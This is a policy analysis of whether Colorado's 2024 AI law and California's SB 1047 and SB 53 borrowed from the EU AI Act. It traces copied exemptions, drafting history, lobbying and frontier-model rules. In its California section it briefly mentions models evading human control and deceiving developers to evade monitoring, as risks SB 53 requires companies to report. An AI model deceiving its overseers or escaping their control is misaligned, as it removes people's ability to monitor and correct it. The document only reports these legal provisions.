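# Do the AI laws of California and Colorado show the influence of the EU AI Act?

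## What the EU AI Act requires and how its influence on another law can be recognised

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. California enacted SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most capable AI models, in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047. Commentators disagree about whether the two states took their ideas from the EU, from the AI companies' own safety policies, or from older American law.

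Two parts of the Act are relevant to that dispute. The natural comparison for Colorado's law is the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and for California's it is the rules for general-purpose models.

### High-risk systems

The Act classifies AI systems by how risky their use is. WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes* describes four levels: prohibited practices such as social scoring, high-risk systems subject to strict requirements, systems whose users must be told that they are dealing with AI, and all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

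The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by the EU product safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices are an example. The second depends on the system's purpose. Annex III lists sensitive fields of use, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

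A system in an Annex III field is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6 gives four cases: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system.

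Most of the duties fall on the provider, which builds the system. It must manage risks, govern its data, keep technical documentation and records, allow for human oversight, and meet transparency and cybersecurity requirements. Deployers, which use the system, have lighter duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include informing workers before a high-risk system is introduced in the workplace and informing people when such a system is used in making decisions about them.

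Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer must then report the results to a public authority. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI uses a high-risk system but does not have to carry out this assessment. Colorado's 2024 law also required impact assessments, but from deployers more generally, so the two laws use the term "impact assessment" for different duties.

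### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform many distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out duties for every provider of such a model. Providers must keep technical documentation of the model's training and testing, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

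The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from others with an equivalent impact. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists further duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for AI), and secure the models and their physical infrastructure.

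These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the EU issued in 2025, sets out in more detail how companies can meet them. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. But the Code is weaker than a standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect because following one creates no legal presumption of compliance. California's SB 53 is better compared with the Code than with the short text of Article 55.

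### Adoption, application and delay

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that its provisions apply in stages over four years.

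The EU introduced part of that staggered schedule in 2026, when it amended the Act through a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, days before the main high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

| Part of the Act | Original date of application | Date after the omnibus |
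|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union said it delayed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were behind schedule. As a result, no company has had to meet those requirements as of December 2026, whereas the duties on general-purpose models have applied for more than a year.

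### The Brussels effect

The spread of EU rules beyond the EU is called the "Brussels effect", a term from a 2012 article and a 2020 book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) built on her work to forecast how far the AI Act would spread. They distinguish two forms of the effect.

A de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no local law requires it. A company first decides whether the European market is worth the cost of compliance. If it stays, it must choose between selling the compliant product everywhere and maintaining a second version for the rest of the world. A single version is attractive when the rules affect early development, because two versions would have to be engineered separately from that point on. It is less attractive when changing the interface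 is enough to comply. On this reasoning, Siegmann and Anderljung thought worldwide compliance plausible for software that manages workers and less likely for credit scoring, whose markets are more regional.

A de jure Brussels effect occurs when another government adopts rules that EU regulation has influenced. There are four channels by which this can happen:

- A government copies the EU's rules because it expects them to serve its own aims.
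- The EU promotes its rules through international bodies, such as those that set technical standards.
- Companies that already comply lobby other governments for similar rules, so that local competitors bear the same costs.
- The EU attaches conditions to trade, as it does when it lets personal data flow more freely to countries with adequate privacy laws.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought trade conditions were an implausible way for the EU to influence AI laws elsewhere, because the draft Act had no comparable clause. They found only one clear European precedent for influence through company lobbying, an environmental management scheme. Voluntary copying is therefore the most likely direct route into an American statute. Legislators can copy a law before or after there is evidence that it works. If Colorado borrowed from the Act's high-risk rules in 2024, it did so before anyone had seen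 them operate.

American law has seldom followed a European model. Siegmann and Anderljung expected voluntary copying mainly in smaller jurisdictions that need compatibility with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. The United States meets neither condition, and it is powerful enough to negotiate exceptions. For example, the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000 let American companies receive personal data from Europe, although US privacy standards were not equivalent to the EU's, until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015.

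The exceptions are mostly state laws. Chemicals reforms in California, Massachusetts and Maine cited EU legislation, in particular REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. California's privacy act of 2018 and Virginia's of 2021 have many similarities with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The chemicals reforms are better evidence of influence because they cited EU law, while the privacy cases, as Siegmann and Anderljung present them, rest largely on similarity. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that if European AI rules influenced American law at all, they would most probably do so through the states. Their forecast concerned the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so it applies more directly to Colorado's law than to California's.

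### Four tests of influence

Two laws can be similar without one having shaped the other. Siegmann and Anderljung note that governments facing the same problem may arrive at the same solution independently, and that a de jure effect requires the EU to have played a causal part. Four tests help to determine whether it did: distinctive shared wording, dates, documented contact between lawmakers and EU officials, and the absence of a common source.

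Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when it is less predictable. Any two laws on AI in hiring will mention employers and applicants, but a drafter who started from a blank page would be unlikely to arrive at the same four exemptions as Article 6. The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf applied a version of this test in a 2012 study, which Siegmann and Anderljung report. He looked in 33 privacy laws outside Europe for ten elements that the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive had added to earlier international texts. Nineteen of the laws contained at least seven of the ten, and thirteen contained at least nine.

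Dates can rule out influence more easily than they can prove it. In 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, California passed a law requiring certain bots to disclose that they are bots, so a later disclosure rule in another state may well derive from California's law. A law can influence others once its draft is public, so the date it takes effect is the wrong one to check. The AI Act had been public in draft since April 2021, and its negotiators had settled the main terms by December 2023, so a state legislator could have worked from it in early 2024, months before it entered into force.

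Documented contact can help show influence when dates and wording leave the question open, especially if someone involved acknowledges the influence. In Brazil, the rapporteur for an AI bill in the lower chamber named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration for proposed changes. Ma Xiuhong, a former Chinese vice minister of commerce, said that China had borrowed from European competition law. A meeting is weaker evidence than such a statement, since lawmakers consult many people and disregard much of what they hear. The lack of a meeting doesn't rule out influence either, because the Act is public and a drafter can copy from it without speaking to anyone in Brussels.

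Even distinctive wording and suggestive dates are weak evidence that one law influenced another if both drew on an earlier text. In privacy law, for example, the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a data protection convention for signature in 1981, and some scholars credit that convention with the later spread of European norms. Greenleaf's count avoids this problem because it includes only what the EU added.

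Product safety law is one possible common source of AI laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that laws in California, New York and Illinois are moving American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. It also points out that the Act follows a template familiar to product-safety lawyers, and the United States has its own product-safety tradition. A legislature could learn from either the European or the American tradition to define the product, name the responsible parties, require checks before sale and collect reports of accidents.

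### A worked example: the definition of an AI system

The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in *Recital 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers a "machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment, and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. Colorado's 2024 law defined the term in closely similar language, and the legislature passed it after the EU's negotiators had reached agreement. Anyone who compared only these two texts could reasonably suspect copying.

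Both definitions, however, follow that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. In the recital, the EU's drafters called for a definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI", partly to encourage convergence between countries. Colorado could have taken its wording from the EU Act, directly from the OECD, or from another text that had already adopted the OECD's terms, and the match alone does not show which.

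The case for borrowing would be much stronger if a state statute repeated a detail that the EU had added. One possible example is the recital's exclusion of systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, provided that the OECD's definition lacks this exclusion.

Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2020 report by Access Now, a digital rights group, which found that many ideas from an EU expert group's ethics guidelines had passed into the OECD's principles on AI. An American law that drew on those principles might therefore show European influence indirectly, but not the influence of the AI Act, because the OECD adopted the principles before the Commission proposed the Act.

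## Colorado's 2024 law and the text it took from Brussels

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, regulated AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), promoters billed the act as the country's first comprehensive AI law. The first version of the bill contained far more European text than the version Polis signed, so the drafting history is better evidence of influence than the finished law.

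### How the law would have worked

The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, meaning one about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

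Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants, and a recruiter interviews only the fifty with the highest scores. The law would have applied even though the recruiter makes the decision, because the score would have counted as a substantial factor in it. Such a factor had to assist in making the decision, be capable of altering its outcome and come from an AI system, and the score meets all three conditions.

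The software company (the developer) and the employer (the deployer) would both have owed applicants "reasonable care" to protect them from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. That standard is vague, so the law paired it with specific procedures. If a company had followed them, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. The developer had to tell the employer what kind of data had trained the software, how it had tested for discrimination, and what the software's known limitations were. The employer had to:

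- run a risk management programme and review it regularly;
- complete an impact assessment, and repeat it every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification;
- tell applicants, before the decision, that it was using the system;
- give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible.

The sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, set out the enforcement rules in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024). A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, and only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. A company had a defence if it discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

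### The clauses that match

Rodriguez introduced the bill in April 2024, about a month after the European Parliament endorsed the AI Act. The first version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained all four exemptions in Article 6(3) of the Act. Two are identical in substance and almost identical in wording. Both texts exempt a system intended to "perform a narrow procedural task" and one intended to "improve the result of a previously completed human activity".

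The third exemption covers systems that detect "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns". Under the EU text, such a system must not replace or influence an earlier human assessment without "proper human review". Colorado's bill kept this condition but changed "proper" to "sufficient". The fourth exemption covers preparatory tasks. The EU text refers here to the uses listed in Annex III, while Colorado's bill refers to a consequential decision. A drafter adapting the European list to a Colorado statute would have had to make that substitution.

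The bill also gave developers of general-purpose models duties that match those in Article 53 of the Act, such as having a copyright policy, and a similar exemption for models released under a free licence. Colorado's drafters replaced the reference to EU copyright law with "federal and state copyright laws", but the clause is especially strong evidence of borrowing, because a bill against discrimination had no obvious need for it.

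Another section followed the labelling rule in Article 50(2) of the Act. It required developers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format, using technical solutions that were "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable". The bill exempted tools that assist with standard editing.

Two amendments removed much of this material. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), prepared for the Senate Judiciary Committee, removed one exemption and shortened the general-purpose duties. Rodriguez's floor amendment then removed another exemption and deleted the general-purpose and labelling sections. The enacted law kept the other two exemptions.

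| Provision | Bill as introduced | Judiciary Committee amendment | Rodriguez's floor amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for narrow procedural tasks | yes | yes | yes |
| Exemption for improving completed human work | yes | yes | no |
| Exemption for detecting decision patterns | yes | yes | yes |
| Exemption for preparatory tasks | yes | no | no |
| General-purpose model duties | yes | shortened | no |
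| Developers must mark synthetic content | yes, in machine-readable form | yes, in any detectable form | no |
| Enforcement | attorney general and district attorneys | attorney general and district attorneys | attorney general only |
| Main start date | 1 July 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 1 February 2026 |

The EU Act entered into force more than two months after Polis signed Colorado's law, so the matching wording cannot have come from companies already complying with the Act. Colorado's section on general-purpose models must derive from a version of the Act later than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no specific rules for such models.

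A common source is also unlikely. The OECD's definition of an AI system can explain why the two laws define the term alike, but it contains no list of exemptions and no copyright duty. Someone copied these passages from the EU text, either directly or through another American bill.

Colorado's version of the two surviving exemptions omitted some of the EU's conditions, including the rule that systems that profile people can't be exempt. The software that scores applicants would probably have been high-risk under the EU law because hiring is on its list of sensitive fields, and under Colorado's because the score could change the outcome.

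### The route through Connecticut and the working group

Earlier in 2024, Connecticut had proposed a law like Colorado's in its Senate Bill 2. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) traces the term "substantial factor" in Colorado's law to that bill. If the European exemptions also came through Connecticut's bill, Colorado's drafters may have copied them without consulting the EU Act. The wording would still originate in the EU Act, but Connecticut's drafters would have been the ones who chose to borrow it.

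Lawmakers in Connecticut and Colorado were in regular contact. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator who promoted Senate Bill 2, chaired the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, and Rodriguez was a member. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, convened the group. By October 2024 it included over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). Outside experts joined its open sessions, while other sessions were only for lawmakers and their staff.

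Miller (2024), in *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, reported for the news service MLex that the group had heard several presentations from EU officials, as well as from privacy lawyers and scholars who followed the AI Act closely. Lawmakers said they wanted this input because a primary goal was interoperability, meaning rules from different jurisdictions that companies could follow together. Rodriguez described the group's attitude as "the EU is doing it, so we can do it".

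Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, acknowledged the EU's influence in this remark, published less than two weeks after the signing. The remark doesn't show which clauses came from Brussels. Rodriguez may have meant that the EU provided a text to copy, or only that its example made regulation look feasible. The matching exemptions support the first reading for at least part of the bill, but the remark is also consistent with the second.

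Miller also said Colorado's definition of a high-risk system resembles the EU's. Both laws use the term and cover many of the same fields, but Colorado's "substantial factor" test is not in Article 6 of the EU Act.

### Dean Ball's argument

The resemblance became a national controversy in February 2025, when the policy writer Dean Ball discussed it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that more than a dozen states were adopting laws strikingly similar to the AI Act. He named ten states besides Colorado with similar bills or plans, including Connecticut, Texas and Virginia. Only Colorado had enacted such a law.

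Ball's best evidence was the wording of the bills. He printed the four exemptions from Article 6(3) beside those in Virginia's House Bill 2094, which repeated all four with small changes. He also compared the impact assessments in the two texts and pointed out that the Texas bill borrowed from the EU's list of prohibited practices. He called it "a fact" that the state bills imported major parts of the AI Act.

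The exemptions support part of this claim. Virginia's bill also shows that European wording kept circulating after Colorado had cut half of it. The National Law Review describes the bill as based on Colorado's law and on a model bill from the working group. Colorado's enacted law had only two of the exemptions, so Virginia's drafters must have taken the other two from elsewhere, perhaps the model bill, Colorado's first draft or the EU Act itself.

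However, similar bills in ten states are not ten independent cases of European influence. In the IAPP open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, lawmakers from the working group said they were working together on bills for 2025 and planned to release draft models. One act of copying could have produced most of the matches Ball found. Purely American models were also circulating. The ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) looks for reused language by comparing state bills with model bills from the human resources software company Workday and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Matching wording between two states is therefore weak evidence of EU influence unless the EU text contains the same words.

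The impact assessments are weaker evidence of EU influence than the exemptions. Unlike the EU's version, Virginia's and Colorado's focus on discrimination and must also cover the system's benefits. Under Colorado's law, the deployer had to keep the assessment on file, and the attorney general could demand it. The EU and Colorado laws both require companies to consider harm in advance, but their questions share little wording.

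Ball also argued that the Future of Privacy Forum's role was in many ways to "facilitate the export of European technology regulation to American state legislatures". He noted that it had a prominent presence in the EU and that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination. But he conceded that nobody could say who had led the drafting.

Jules Polonetsky, the organisation's chief executive, rejected this on 25 February 2025. He wrote that the organisation "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states" and had served as a neutral facilitator for a working group whose agenda lawmakers controlled. He added that it had played no part in the Texas bill and received over 90 per cent of its funding from the private sector. He nevertheless announced that the organisation would stop supporting the group to protect its own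 reputation for neutrality.

The dispute is mostly about the organisation's intentions, which can't be determined from the bill texts. Rice and colleagues, who worked there, wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals", so its role went beyond hosting. But this doesn't establish that it aimed to export European law. The EU presentations, Rodriguez's remark and the copied exemptions are evidence of European influence on Colorado whatever the organisation intended.

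The campaign lost momentum soon afterwards. Virginia's governor vetoed House Bill 2094 in March 2025. The R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work* reports that the sponsor of the Texas bill replaced it with a much narrower version that month. It adds that some consumer groups disliked the bills because they expected companies to avoid the requirements by having a person approve whatever the system recommended. In April, Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025) quoted Maroney as saying the working group was "on pause".

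### The American parts of the law

Most of the enacted law drew on existing American law. Rice and colleagues observe that US civil rights laws already protect people in the fields covered by consequential decisions, such as employment, education and housing. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination lists protected traits as those laws do, and its exception for private clubs comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The legislature placed the statute among the state's consumer protection laws, so a violation counted as an unfair trade practice.

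An employer's risk management programme also had to be reasonable in light of an American text, the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The committee amendment added an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as an alternative. The duty of reasonable care is another difference from the EU. Ball himself pointed out that the state bills made developers liable for negligence just as the EU was backing away from its own attempt to impose liability for AI.

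The "substantial factor" test came out of an American argument about how much a machine must contribute to a decision before a law applies. New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools covered only those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation that found only 18 published audits among 391 employers subject to that law. Civil rights groups saw such results as a reason for a broader test. Industry representatives replied that covering anything that "facilitates" a decision could include spreadsheets and scheduling tools. Colorado's wording was a compromise that, according to Rice and colleagues, neither side supported.

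Colorado's AI law applied to decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", a phrase that Rice and colleagues trace to the GDPR. The privacy laws of Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut already used this language to let people opt out of profiling that leads to such decisions, and Colorado's AI law referred to the opt-out right in the state's privacy act. Because the drafters could have taken the phrase from Colorado's existing privacy law, it is evidence of the GDPR's earlier influence rather than the AI Act's.

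The law that Polis signed had an American purpose, standard of care and enforcement, to which its drafters added some European clauses. Ball's word "importations" fits the first draft much better.

### Delay and replacement

Polis signed the law with "reservations", fearing that it would harm small AI companies in the state. He criticised its "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to simplify it before it took effect. A state task force reported in early 2025 that the parties agreed on only a few minor changes. They still disagreed firmly about the definition of "substantial factor" and the duty of care, the provisions that determined whom the law covered and what it required.

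The legislature postponed the start date instead. Clark Hill's *Long Saga of Colorado AI Act Appears to Have Come to Close* (2026) describes several delays and a special session that Polis called in August 2025. In 2026 a working group published a new proposal, and Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 a few weeks later. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), the bill incorporated most of the group's revisions. The House passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1.

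Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, before the 2024 law was due to take effect on 30 June (Morrison Foerster 2026), so the 2024 law never applied to anyone. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Goodwin links the repeal to wider concern about overregulation, and cites the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its AI Act as another sign of it. That agreement came too late to have prompted the Colorado proposal.

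The new law drops the term "high-risk" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The two exemptions that Colorado had taken from Article 6 disappeared with the old definition. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) also lists the duties that deployers no longer have: reasonable care, risk management, impact assessments, annual reviews and public summaries. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, the law instead allocates liability between companies under existing anti-discrimination law. The risk programme and impact assessment resembled European duties, but most of the text that can be shown to come from the EU had already been removed in 2024.

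The employer in the hiring example must still disclose its use of the software, explain an adverse result, and keep records for at least three years. A rejected applicant can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must be trained, have authority to overturn the decision, and consider the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the software. These rights resemble data protection law more than the AI Act's product safety approach.

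The 2024 law had authorised the attorney general to write detailed rules on the risk programmes and impact assessments it required of deployers. The repeal ended both requirements, so it also changed the attorney general's task.

California addressed similar questions through its privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed to regulate technology that "facilitates" human decisions, then narrowed this in a 2024 draft to technology that "substantially facilitates" them, and adopted final rules in 2025. Both states thus moved towards a narrower test for which technology their rules cover. California's rules centre on a right to opt out of automated decision-making, whereas Colorado's new law gives people a right to correction and human review after an adverse decision.

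## California's frontier-model bills and the companies' safety frameworks

Colorado regulated decisions about jobs and loans, while California's two main bills addressed catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its narrower successor, SB 53, a year later.

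### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 1047's requirements for developers. Before training a model, they would have had to adopt a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable.

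The bill also required developers to hire outside auditors, and companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have updated the bill's scope and set auditing standards. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

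Little of this resembles the EU AI Act. In *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared nine state, European and company frameworks and concluded that SB 1047 went much further than the Act's rules for general-purpose models. EU legislators never considered mandatory shutdown or duties on computing providers. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

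In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could create a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His other main objection was that the bill did not consider "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

Newsom's second objection, that the bill ignored how a system is used, sounds like the EU's approach to high-risk systems. His veto message didn't mention the EU or request a bill focused only on high-risk uses, although Fortune (2024) reported that he had called for one. He asked for rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities and promised to work with legislators and experts on them. His complaint about computing thresholds would also apply to part of the AI Act, which uses one for general-purpose models.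 The law he signed a year later kept the threshold and contained no rules for high-risk uses.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law does not cover a business that only builds an app on another company's model.

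The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

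A company with $2 billion in revenue that trains such a model, for example, must publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. The law does not prescribe any particular threshold or safeguard, but the company must follow its published framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

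When the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and summaries of the company's risk assessments. It can do this in a system card, the document that developers usually publish with a new model. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries stay confidential.

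The company must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as an incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can count without any injury, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from September 2025, called the requirement to report such deception a world first.

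Employees who work on these risks may report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made to satisfy opponents, which included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing independent audits that would have started in 2030. Contractors also lost their whistleblower protection. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that the bill was weakened after the technology industry lobbied against it.

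### SB 53 and the Code of Practice

SB 53 and its closest European counterpart, the voluntary Code of Practice, differ on every point in this table.

| | SB 53 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations; main duties also require $500 million in revenue | 10^25 operations; the AI Office can designate smaller models |
| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Also large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
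| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Outside evaluation | Company discloses whether it used any | Required, with exceptions |
| Who sees the safety documents | The public, with redactions | Mainly the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

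California's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so it would cover fewer models. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen more between that and the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. SB 1047 adopted it, and SB 53 kept it. The EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 a few weeks after the order, and according to CSIS they used the American figure as a benchmark. Any influence on this point therefore went from the United States to the EU.

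The gap in fines is wider still. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's 3 per cent fine would be €300 million. It applies to violations of the Act, not of the Code, which is voluntary. The EU also defines a serious incident much more broadly, to include environmental damage and infringements of fundamental rights, as Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

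California is stricter about publication. According to Wiener's press release, companies disclose information privately to an agency under EU law, while their disclosures under California law are less detailed but public. The Code does call for some publication, but only where necessary for certain purposes.

CSIS found four measures in all nine of the frameworks it compared: a written safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It concluded that governments largely agree on how a developer should manage a dangerous model but disagree about which models and dangers to cover. Someone drafting from the European text would probably have carried over some of its scope, as Colorado's first draft did.

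### Three possible sources

The order of events rules out some explanations of SB 53 and makes others more likely.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order sets a threshold of 10^26 operations |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework; EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047; an EU envoy testifies in Sacramento |
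| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes a group of experts |
| 17 June 2025 | The experts publish their final report |
| 8 July 2025 | Wiener adds safety frameworks and incident reports to SB 53 |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU publishes the final Code of Practice |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

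The EU tried to influence California. Gerard de Graaf, its senior digital envoy to Silicon Valley, told the Assembly's privacy committee in February 2024 that his colleagues in Brussels were following the state's bills "very closely". In May he told Miller that he was advising lawmakers on SB 1047 and two other bills, AB 2930 on discrimination by automated systems and AB 3211 on watermarking AI-generated images. He said the three together would cover about 80 per cent of what the AI Act regulates.

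That figure measures overlap in subject matter and doesn't show that anyone copied European text. Much of the overlap must have come from the other two bills, since the Act also deals with high-risk systems and synthetic content. De Graaf called the relationship "a two-way street", and the most far-reaching parts of SB 1047 had no European equivalent.

The evidence for SB 53 is better. In their analyses of July and September 2025, the committee's staff wrote that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". In July they explained that all three allowed flexibility in deciding whom the rules cover. The AI Act lets regulators look beyond computing power, and the July bill let California's attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. The September amendments took that power away, and under the final law the Department of Technology can only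 recommend new definitions to the legislature. The legislature thus removed most of the one feature that the committee had linked to the EU.

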